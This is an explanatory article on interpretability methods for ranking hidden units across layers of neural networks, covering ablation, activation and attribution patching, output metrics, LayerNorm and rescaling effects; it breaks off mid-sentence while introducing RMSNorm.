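# Comparing the importance of hidden units in different layers of a neural network

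## Hidden units, interventions and the effects they are ranked by

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results on. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each element of a hidden layer is a hidden unit, or neuron. A trained network may have a few dozen hidden units or many millions, and they do not all matter equally to its output. The usual way to find out which ones matter, borrowed from neuroscience, is to damage one part and see what goes wrong. Morcos and Barrett (2018) reason in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that the more important a neuron is, the more deleting it should hurt performance. They used the method to show that "cat neurons", which are active only for pictures of cats, were no more important to image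 classifiers than neurons with no obvious preference.

The method gives each unit one number, so it is natural to sort the units by that number. The resulting list is fairly easy to interpret within one layer but much harder across layers, partly because of how the numbers are produced.

### A small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network that is small enough to describe completely. It classifies images of handwritten digits. The input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Then come a hidden layer of 20 units, another of 10, and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. Every hidden unit does the same two things:

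$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij} h_j, \qquad h'_i = f(a_i + b_i)$$

Here $h_j$ are the outputs of the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ are the unit's weights, $b_i$ is a constant called the bias, and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. Meyes and colleagues left out the bias and used the ReLU for $f$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result $h'_i$ is the unit's activation on that input. In a convolutional network, the standard older design for images, the same weights slide across the whole image and produce a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. In these networks, "unit" means the whole feature map.

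The ten output numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is, typically minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer, averaged over examples. Some texts, including *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), call it the "cost function". Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives that measure how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output back to the input, and in doing so also produces the derivative of the loss with respect to every activation, which is used below.

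The trained network classified 94.64% of the test images correctly. Meyes and colleagues then silenced one hidden unit at a time. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, with most of the damage on the digit 1. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but *raised* accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Even among twenty units in one layer, then, the ranking depends on whether one measures overall accuracy or accuracy on a particular digit. Removing two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses, so these losses are not shares of a fixed total.

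### The residual stream and LayerNorm

Large language models are transformers, and two features of that design bear on any comparison between layers. One is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The embedding is the vector that stands for a token (a word or piece of a word) at the start. An attention layer then adds a vector that carries information from other tokens, and an MLP layer, which is a small network much like the digit classifier, adds another:

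$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers. A layer 2 neuron's contribution to the residual stream stays there up to the logits unless a later layer cancels it.

The other feature is LayerNorm, an operation that Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to make training faster and more stable. For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries it computes

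$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

where training sets $g_i$ and $b_i$. Multiply the whole vector by ten and the output stays the same. Ba and colleagues applied this to the summed inputs of a hidden layer; transformers commonly apply it to the residual stream at the entrance to each layer and once more before the logits. Some use RMSNorm, a simpler version that drops the mean and the bias, as in the language model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied. LayerNorm is part of the network. It has nothing to do with score normalisation, the rescaling of importance scores after the fact, though the names are easy to confuse.

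### Ablation and patching

An intervention replaces a unit's activation with a chosen value while the network runs. Everything upstream stays the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream. McGrath and colleagues use the notation of causal inference and write $\mathrm{do}(h = r)$ for replacing the activation $h$ with $r$. The common interventions differ only in the choice of $r$ and in the run where the replacement is made.

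| Intervention | Replacement value $r$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 0 | What if the unit put out nothing? |
| Ablation to the mean | The unit's average over a data set | What if the unit had its typical value, whatever the input? |
| Ablation by resampling | Its activation on another input, drawn at random | What if the unit carried realistic but irrelevant information? |
| Patching, corrupted into clean ("noising") | Its activation on a chosen contrasting input | Is the unit's normal value necessary for the behaviour? |
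| Patching, clean into corrupted ("denoising") | Its activation on the original input | Is that value sufficient to restore the behaviour? |

Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, but a transformer component may never take that value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers, because those layers all read from the same residual stream. In its experiments, the researchers had to keep more of the model with zero ablation than with mean ablation to get the same performance. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, also describes zero ablation as outside the normal range of activations by construction.

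Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two reasons why replacing an activation can hurt performance. The replacement deletes the information the activation carried about the input, which is the effect people want to measure. It may also insert false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing small, they replace the activation with the constant $r$ that hurts performance least. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to name the right person at the end of a sentence, the effect of this replacement for the median component was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resampling. Most of a component's measured importance can therefore come from the replacement value. The components were attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention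 layer) and whole MLP layers. Replacing a single neuron probably disturbs the residual stream less, so the percentages may not carry over to neurons.

Patching can test for a more specific role than ablation can. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a unit will have an effect if the unit matters for anything about this prompt, including that it is in English. If the researcher instead copies in the unit's activation from "The Louvre is in", nearly everything except the landmark stays the same, so only units that deal with the landmark should show an effect.

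The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose a later unit becomes active only if units A and B are both active. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising detects A. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, so denoising gives A a score of zero. If either unit is enough to activate the later one, denoising detects A and noising gives it a score of zero.

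### Output metrics

The researcher also has to choose the single number in which to record a change: the output metric. The effect of an intervention is the change that it causes in this number. Loss and accuracy have already appeared. For language models a common choice is the logit difference, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in it by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run, so that 0 usually means no restoration and 1 means full restoration. Others record the probability of the right answer, or its logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full output distribution $P$ of the intact network with the distribution $Q$ after the intervention:

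$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

These metrics can disagree badly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. The divergence measures every departure from the intact output, helpful or harmful. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping a name, the logit difference identified both of the attention heads known to push against the right answer, while probability identified only one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can make a patch that merely breaks the model look like an improvement, because a corrupted run often strongly favors the wrong answer.

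### The exact ablation ranking and a cheaper estimate

For a fixed intervention and metric, one can compute the exact ablation ranking by ablating each unit in turn, measuring each effect on the same data and sorting the units by effect. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) call this the oracle ranking in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, and distinguish sorting by the signed change in loss from sorting by its absolute size. Only the absolute version treats a unit whose removal *lowers* the loss as important. Both versions are exact for removing single units but don't measure the effect of removing several together.

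Intervening on each unit separately also takes a lot of computation, because each unit requires its own evaluation of the network on the data. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 4,224 feature maps in its convolutional layers and so requires 4,224 evaluations. Anyone who removes units one by one would have to repeat the evaluations after each removal. The number is much larger for a language model, because researchers often treat a neuron at each token position as a separate target. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put it at 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

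Hence the interest in cheaper scores, and the most important of these comes from the gradient. Write $L(h)$ for the loss as a function of one unit's activation. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual activation, evaluated at zero, gives

$$L(0) \approx L(h) + (0 - h)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

$$L(0) - L(h) \approx -\,h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

The left side of the second line is the effect of ablation to zero. The right side is, up to sign, the gradient times the activation, which backpropagation computes for all units at once. Molchanov and colleagues describe the expansion as being near zero, but the derivative in their formula is evaluated at the current activation. They take the absolute value on each example before averaging over examples, because the signed values average to nearly zero in a well-trained network. For a feature map, they first average the product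 over all positions in the map. If the replacement is $r$ instead of zero, the same argument gives $(r-h)\,\partial L/\partial h$. This is attribution patching, which by Kramár and colleagues' count requires two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every unit in the network.

The estimate ignores curvature, omitting the term $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 L''(\xi)$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $h$. Suppose the metric is $\max(0, h-1)$. At $h=3$ its value is 2 and its slope is 1, so the estimate for ablation to zero is a fall of 3, but the true fall is 2. At $h=0.5$ the slope is zero, so the estimate for patching in the value 3 is no effect, but the true effect is a rise of 2. Kramár and colleagues found errors of this second kind in real models, especially in attention, where the function that sets the attention weights is often in a flat region.

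### Comparing a unit in layer 2 with a unit in layer 20

Pruning a network and finding the units behind a behaviour can both require a single ranking across all layers. Pruning makes a network smaller and faster, and the method of Molchanov and colleagues does this by removing the lowest-scoring feature map, whichever layer it is in. If one layer's scores are all low for a reason unrelated to importance, the method prunes that layer first. To find the units behind a behaviour, Kramár and colleagues propose ranking all units by the fast estimate and then checking them by actual patching, starting from the highest, so a layer with inflated scores would use up the checks.

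Suppose that ablating unit A in layer 2 raises the loss by 0.02, and that ablating unit B in layer 20 raises it by 0.01. A's measured effect is twice B's, provided that both measurements used the same data and the difference exceeds the sampling noise, but this doesn't establish that A is twice as important. Zero may be far from A's usual activations and close to B's, in which case setting each unit to zero changes A more. The shares of deletion and spoofing may also differ. If deletion accounts for a tenth of A's effect and half of B's, losing the information in A raises the loss by 0.002 and losing the information in B raises it by 0.005, which reverses the order. The change in A also passes through eighteen more layers than the change in B, and those layers may amplify it or compensate for it. If the two effects are gradient estimates, the error in A's may be larger, because there is more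 non-linear computation between A and the loss.

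## What it takes for two effects to be on a common scale

If ablating unit A raises the loss by 0.02 and ablating unit B raises it by 0.01, ranking A above B on that basis rests on three assumptions. Both effects must be measured with the same output metric on the same data. The doses, meaning the sizes of the changes that the interventions make to the units' activations, must be comparable. If the effects are estimates, the estimation error must also not depend on the layer.

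It is easy to mix metrics when the numbers come from different experiments. For example, suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 50%, a logit difference of 0. Ablating unit A lowers the logit difference by 2 and the probability by 38 percentage points. Ablating unit B lowers them by 1 and by 23 points. A has the larger effect on both metrics. But if one experiment measured A's effect on probability and another measured B's effect on the logit difference, A scores 0.38 and B scores 1, so B ranks above A.

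Changing two units' activations by different amounts can reverse their ranking, even when both effects are measured with the same metric. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1 times any decrease in unit A's activation, and by 0.4 times any decrease in unit B's. A's activation averages 4 and stays between 3.5 and 4.5, while B's averages 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. Ablation to zero raises the loss by an average of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A ranks higher. But neither activation normally moves more than 0.5 from its average, and a decrease of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B, which ranks B higher.

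Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with exact patching for the attention heads of GPT-2. A head in layer 4, known for detecting repeated words, had the 7th largest effect but only the 27th largest estimate, because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. The head would have stayed 7th if every estimate had been too small by the same factor.

### Order and ratio

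Saying that A matters twice as much as B requires more of the scale than saying that A matters more than B. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, but only multiplying them all by a common factor preserves their ratios. For example, if the loss is 3, and ablating A raises it by 2 and ablating B by 1, then perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from 20 to 148 for A and to 55 for B. A has the larger effect on both measures, but its effect is 2 times B's in loss and 3.7 times B's in perplexity.

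Errors in estimates work similarly. If every estimate is half the true effect, the order and ratios are both right. If every estimate is 0.01 too high, the order is right but the ratios are wrong. If the estimates are half the true effect in layer 2 and exact in layer 20, the order and ratios are right within each layer, but a ranking that combines the two layers can be wrong. So good results within layers are no evidence that a score works across layers.

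### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Some scores depend on how the weights happen to encode a function and not just on the function. In ReLU networks there is a simple test for this. For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ by $c$, divide its outgoing weight $v$ by $c$, and get the same contribution to the next layer for every input $x$:

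$$v\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b) \;=\; \frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\; c\,w\cdot x + c\,b)$$

Suppose a unit's activation is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, so that it contributes 6 to the input of a unit in the next layer. With $c = 10$, the activation becomes 20 and the outgoing weight 0.3, and the contribution is still 6. The network computes the same function, so a measure of the unit's importance should not change. The table also assumes that the incoming weights have a norm of 5 and that the unit's average activation is 1.

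| Score | Before | After | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 | No |
| Gradient of the next unit's input with respect to the activation | 3 | 0.3 | No |
| Norm of the incoming weights | 5 | 50 | No |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Fall in the next unit's input after ablation to zero | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Fall in the next unit's input after ablation to the mean | 3 | 3 | Yes |

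The gradient of the loss is the gradient in the table times a factor that the rescaling does not change, so it also falls to a tenth of its original value. The effect of an ablation on the loss stays the same, because everything after the unit receives the same values as before.

The test matters most for comparisons between layers. If we apply $c = 10$ to every unit in layer 2 and to none in layer 20, the ranking by activation within each layer stays the same, but the layer 2 units all move up in the merged list. With a large enough factor, every active unit in layer 2 outranks every unit in layer 20, and with a small enough factor the reverse happens.

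The test also rules out changing every activation by the same amount, which is the most obvious way to make the changes equal. Adding 1 to the activation raises the next unit's input by 3 in the original network and by 0.3 in the rescaled one. The size of the change has to be set relative to a quantity that scales with the activation, such as its distance from zero, its standard deviation or the difference from its value on another input.

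The same problem arises in research on the flatness of the loss around a trained network. In *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022) restricted their analysis to networks in which the incoming weights of different units have roughly equal norms. They argue that without this restriction, two networks that compute the same function can have very different loss landscapes, for instance because one is stretched in some directions.

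Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, makes these scales less arbitrary because it favors the version of a unit whose incoming and outgoing norms are equal. In the example, the sum is 34 before the rescaling and about 2,500 after it. If the two norms were exactly equal, the incoming norm would be the square root of their product, which passes the test (it is 15 both times). So a score that fails the test may still rank the units of a particular trained network usefully. But that depends on the training settings, and someone would have to check the balance in each layer before relying on the score.

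The exact version of the test requires ReLU or another activation function that scales in the same way. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, doesn't scale this way, so multiplying the incoming weights by 10 changes more than the size of the unit's output. In many newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is a plain weighted sum. The test works for these neurons if one rescales only the weights of that sum.

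A measure must pass this test to put effects on a common scale, but passing is not enough. The share of inputs that activate a ReLU unit passes, but it doesn't measure an effect at all. Gradient times activation also passes, but Molchanov and colleagues found that its raw values compare poorly between layers.

### Probabilities, logits and accuracy

A metric can be the same for all units and still be a poor one. Probabilities saturate, which is why Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer to score contributions to the logit. Their method, DeepLIFT, takes the difference between the output and its value on a reference input and divides it among the units. In their example the output is a sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax, applied to $x_1 + x_2$. The reference is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, where the output is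 0.5. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole rise of 0.5. With $x_1 = x_2 = 100$, the output is still almost 1, and each input gets 0.25. The score of $x_1$ therefore halves from the first case to the second, even though its value doubles, whereas at the logit its score rises from 50 to 100.

Ablation does worse on this example than DeepLIFT. When both inputs are 100, setting either one to zero barely changes the probability, so both have an effect of practically zero, even though the logit falls by 100.

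With a softmax over several classes, adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so a unit can change a raw logit without affecting the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a unit's average contribution over all classes. Using the difference between two logits is simpler, because anything they share cancels.

Logits can also saturate if a model is designed to cap them. Google's Gemma-2-9B passes its final logits $o$ through a soft cap, $\kappa\tanh(o/\kappa)$. If $\kappa = 30$, for example, raising a logit from 30 to 60 before the cap raises it from 22.8 to 28.9 after it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that first-order estimates of patching effects were less accurate in this model than in the other models tested, where the median error was 0.05% to 3.8% of the measured value. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47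 of 71 tasks, and in none after the researchers removed the cap.

Metrics can also rank units differently when effects are averaged over examples. Suppose that ablating unit A lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6 on one prompt, and ablating unit B lowers it from 0.1 to 0.05 on another, which the model already gets wrong. A's effect is six times as large in probability, but B's is larger in log loss, 0.69 against 0.41, because log loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities before and after ablation. Both effects are zero in accuracy because neither answer changes, and many units will tie in this way on a small test set.

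Ranking units by their effect on accuracy may even understate the importance of a whole layer. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which push all logits about equally and change the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the activations of three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, and the loss rose in each case. Neurons that mainly affect confidence should rarely change which token is ranked first, so a ranking by accuracy would probably put them near the bottom.

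Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference as metrics by patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five neighboring layers at a time, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping in a different subject, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens in probability but only 1.22 times in logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics rank the positions in opposite orders. This experiment compared positions in a prompt, not units, but the same reversal could occur with units.

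Measuring effects in probability failed to detect one of the two heads that push against the right name, because the right name already had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run and no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of 0.027. After a stronger corruption, which replaced every name with an unrelated one, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable in probability, though both were still detectable in logit difference.

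### Errors that depend on the layer

Attribution patching estimates a patching effect from the gradient, so it ignores curvature. For a metric $M$, an activation $h$ and a dose $\delta$, its leading error is the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 M''(h)$. This term grows with the square of the dose, while the estimate grows in proportion to the dose, so the relative error is roughly proportional to the dose. If a researcher patches units in layer 2 with twice the dose used in another layer, the relative error in layer 2 is about twice as large, even if the gradient and curvature are the same in both layers. Matching the doses also removes this source of difference between the layers' estimates.

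The error can arise at the unit itself, and it can be very large near a ReLU's threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is 10.1, gradient times input is about a hundred times the true effect.

The error can also arise from cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through its influence on later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues try to prevent this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time with the gradient through one layer's output set to zero, and averaging the absolute estimates. Cancellation seems to explain only some of the underestimates that this method corrects. Of the three neurons they highlight as having the largest improvements, two had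 direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. Error from cancellation does depend on the layer, because a neuron in the last layer has no later layers through which an indirect effect could offset its direct effect.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. In three model families, the curvature of the metric as a whole was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the unit's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was close to zero (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them worse.

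The only breakdown of this error by layer comes from Zhang and Wang, who used a small language model, Pythia-410M, and the task of naming the right person at the end of a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Among the heads with large effects, the second-order term was largest relative to the estimate in layers 11 to 15, where the heads that solve the task are, and not in the earliest layers, even though those have the most network after them. This is one model and one task, but it suggests that the error depends on the behavior as well as on depth. If so, no fixed correction per layer would remove it.

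Researchers had most often suspected LayerNorm of making the gradient estimate inaccurate. Baroni and colleagues quote Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, as calling LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". The worry is reasonable. Suppose a residual stream has two entries, (10, 1), and a simplified LayerNorm only scales it to length 1. The second entry becomes about 0.10. Ablating a component that contributes (10, 0) changes the stream to (0, 1), so the second entry becomes 1 after scaling, a rise of 0.90. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.10, because the component points almost exactly along the stream, and scaling cancels any small change in that direction.

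Baroni and colleagues tested the suspicion by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, one at a time, and trained the model a little after each removal so it could adapt. The models got only slightly worse. As a control, they gave other copies the same extra training with LayerNorm left in. They then patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before each block on 480 prompts of the name task and compared the estimates with the exact effects. The estimates were no better without LayerNorm, with an average improvement over layers of −0.026 in the summed error and a standard deviation of 0.082.

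Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the scale of the final LayerNorm as fixed. The average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control, but exactly 0% in the model without LayerNorm, because nothing non-linear remains on the direct path. LayerNorm therefore causes all of the error for direct effects but, in this test, no detectable part of the error for total effects. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the error for total effects comes from the other non-linearities, which in GPT-2 are the attention softmax and the activation functions of the MLP layers.

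I would not extend this result to single neurons without a further test. Patching the whole residual stream is about the largest intervention possible, and the other non-linearities may mask an error from LayerNorm that would be visible with a smaller one. The model without LayerNorm also had time to adapt, and it may do the task a little differently. The experiment does show that dealing with LayerNorm alone would not make gradient estimates reliable.

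The errors affect rankings more in some models than in others. Zhang and Wang ranked all attention heads by estimated effect and again by exact patching, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B, so 68% to 86% of pairs were in the right order. They did not separate pairs within a layer from pairs across layers. The estimated sizes of the effects were less reliable than their order. For the five heads or other components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task.

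Adding the second-order term usually reduces this error. On the name task in GPT-2, it lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. For neurons measured after their activation function, the correction removed only 2% to 7% of the error, so the results for heads don't reliably predict those for neurons.

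Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied the neurons of Gemma-2-9B and two larger models. On a single prompt, attribution patching's errors for many neurons in a layer have the same sign. They therefore measured the effects of a small sample of each layer's neurons exactly and shifted the layer's remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The shift preserves the signed order of the unmeasured neurons within a layer, but it can change their order across layers if the layers need different shifts. A researcher who looked at one layer at a time would miss such errors in the order across layers. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the shift matters mainly for the many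 neurons with smaller effects.

### Whether a shared loss is enough

Every unit in a network affects the same loss, so a rise of 0.02 is the same size whichever layer it comes from. But Zhang and colleagues note that patching effects are also relative to the chosen intervention, so a shared metric is not enough to put two effects on a common scale.

Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL show how much the choice of intervention can matter. When the corruption was noise, the effects of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. When the corruption was a swapped subject, the peak was hardly visible, and it was 2 to 5 times lower across window sizes. Someone comparing layer 16 with layer 30 would therefore have reached a different conclusion from each corruption, even with the same model and metric. The strength of the corruption doesn't explain all of the difference, because noise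 also disrupts the network's normal workings. On the name task, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but after noise they gave it 0.26 and the wrong name 0.21.

Nor does a shared loss make the gradient estimates for layers 2 and 20 equally accurate.

The objection is right in one case, when the goal is to delete the single unit whose removal increases the loss least. Exact effects of ablation to zero can then be compared across all layers without adjustment. Deleting the unit is the intervention itself, so there is no other intervention size to match, and an exact measurement has no estimation error to correct.

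## Why some layers influence the output more than others

The exact effects of deleting single units can be compared across layers without adjustment, but most rankings rely on gradients, activations or patches, which can give all the units in a layer high or low scores. High scores sometimes mean that the units really do matter more, and sometimes only that the layer has larger activations than its neighbors. The main causes of these differences between layers are amplification by later layers, the number of units in a layer, redundancy and, in transformers, the growth of the residual stream.

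### Amplification by later layers

Let $h_l$ be the list of activations in layer $l$. The Jacobian $J_{l+1}$ is the table of derivatives of every activation in layer $l+1$ with respect to every activation in layer $l$. A small change $\delta$ in layer $l$ becomes $J_{l+1}\delta$ one layer later, $J_{l+2}J_{l+1}\delta$ two layers later, and so on up to the last layer $L$. Its effect on the output metric $M$ is therefore

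$$\Delta M \approx (\nabla_{h_L} M)^\top J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}\,\delta$$

To change a single unit, let $\delta$ have one non-zero entry.

Because the Jacobians multiply, small differences between them compound quickly. If every layer scales a change by 0.9, the change shrinks to 0.12 times its original size after 20 layers. With a factor of 1.1, it grows to 6.7 times its original size, which is about 55 times as large as in the first case.

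In the network with the factor of 0.9, a typical change in layer 2 affects the output about as much as a typical change in layer 22, even though its effect per unit of change is about an eighth as large. The layers that weaken the effect of a change in layer 2 also shrink the differences between inputs. If activations in layer 2 typically vary by 1 from input to input, those in layer 22 vary by about 0.12. A typical change in layer 2 is therefore about eight times as large, which offsets its smaller effect per unit. When all directions shrink alike, the trend in the gradient is a product of the measurement, which applies the same absolute change to layers with different scales.

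The Jacobians of real networks amplify changes in some directions more than in others, so part of the difference in influence between layers is real. Suppose each of the 20 layers after layer 2 multiplies changes in one direction by 1.1 and changes in another by 0.9. If two units in layer 2 have the same normal variation but each feeds a different one of these directions, one affects the last layer about 55 times as much as the other. A layer has more influence when its units mostly feed directions that later layers amplify, and an importance score should reflect this.

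### The number of units in a layer

Suppose removing a unit raises the loss by 0.02. If we replace the unit with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but removing one copy raises the loss by only about 0.01. With ten copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weights, removing one would raise the loss by about 0.002.

A layer's width can also affect how much each of its units influences the output. VGG-16 has 64 feature maps in each of its first two convolutional layers and 512 in each of its last six. If every layer were equally important and all the maps within a layer contributed equally, a map in the first two layers would have eight times the effect of one in the last six. This is one plausible reason why ablation effects in VGG-16 fall with depth.

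This difference matters to someone who wants to delete one feature map, since deleting one of 512 does less damage than deleting one of 64. But it can mislead someone who wants to know which layer contributes more to the output. That person would do better to remove the same share of each layer, as Meyes and colleagues did in 2019 with VGG-19, a slightly deeper image classifier. They silenced groups of similar feature maps that made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of a layer, using each map in the layer once as the starting point for a group, and averaged the loss of accuracy over all groups. Ten percent of a layer is 6 maps in the narrowest layers and 51 in the widest, so this design compares layers rather than units.

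Layers 33 and 46, the eleventh and fifteenth of the sixteen convolutional layers, stood out. (The numbering counts every operation in the network.) Width can't explain this, because the last eight convolutional layers, including these two, all have 512 maps. The layers' ranking by influence also depended on how much the researchers removed. Removing 25% instead of 10% did much more damage in layers 7, 17 and 20 but made almost no difference in layer 40.

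Silencing a map may have disturbed some layers more than others in this experiment. Meyes and colleagues silenced a map by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, but VGG-19 included batch normalisation, a step after each convolution that shifts and rescales each map by constants fixed in training. If they left this step in place, the silenced map would still have output a constant, and the difference between this constant and the map's usual values may differ from layer to layer.

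### Redundancy and bottlenecks

Meyes and colleagues suggest that layers 33 and 46 may hold features that no other layer duplicates. Removing one of two units that carry the same signal may have no effect, so duplication can completely hide a unit's role. When only one unit in a layer carries the signal, removing that unit has the full effect of losing the signal.

The small digit classifier from the same study contains units that partly duplicate each other. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of all sixes, although it had classified those same images correctly when they removed only one of the two units. A duplicated unit's low score therefore correctly measures the effect of removing that unit alone, but it is a poor guide to how much the network depends on the information the unit carries. Later layers can also lower a unit's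 score by compensating for its removal.

The ablation effect measures what the rest of the network currently relies on, which may be much more than it needs. After removing 25% of the maps in layer 33 or 46 of VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues trained the network for one more pass through the training data. This brought its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five it rates highest) back to within one percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% of a layer's maps removed, further training brought it back to within four points.

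A bottleneck, the opposite of redundancy, is a place that all information has to pass through. In a plain chain of layers, every layer is a bottleneck, because setting all its units to zero makes the output independent of the input. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took trained networks and reset one layer at a time to the weights it had before training. In a network with three layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer greatly harmed performance, while resetting the others had little effect. Resetting the later layers did less harm when the layers were wider. In ResNets, which are image classifiers with residual connections, most blocks could be reset without much harm. On the CIFAR-10 images, resetting a block raised the error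 rate of the 152-layer version from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. On the harder ImageNet task, the average increase for the 50-layer version was from 34.74% to 38.54%. These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the size of the feature maps changes and the residual connection can't simply copy its input.

A layer can be necessary even if the network tolerates having it reset to its starting weights. Giving any layer of the digit network new random weights from the same distribution, instead of its own starting weights, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The later layers were therefore clearly necessary, but their original random weights were good enough. Resetting all the tolerant layers of the 152-layer ResNet together also seriously harmed its performance, so the effect of resetting several layers can't be predicted by adding up the effects of resetting each one.

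### The growth of the residual stream

A transformer layer's write is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Suppose a write has a norm (length) of 1 and is at right angles to the stream. It turns the stream by 5.7 degrees if the stream's norm is 10, but by only 0.57 degrees if the norm is 100.

The turn matters because of where the normalisation sits. In a pre-norm transformer, which is the usual design today, each layer normalises the stream before using it. Leaving out the learned constants, RMSNorm computes

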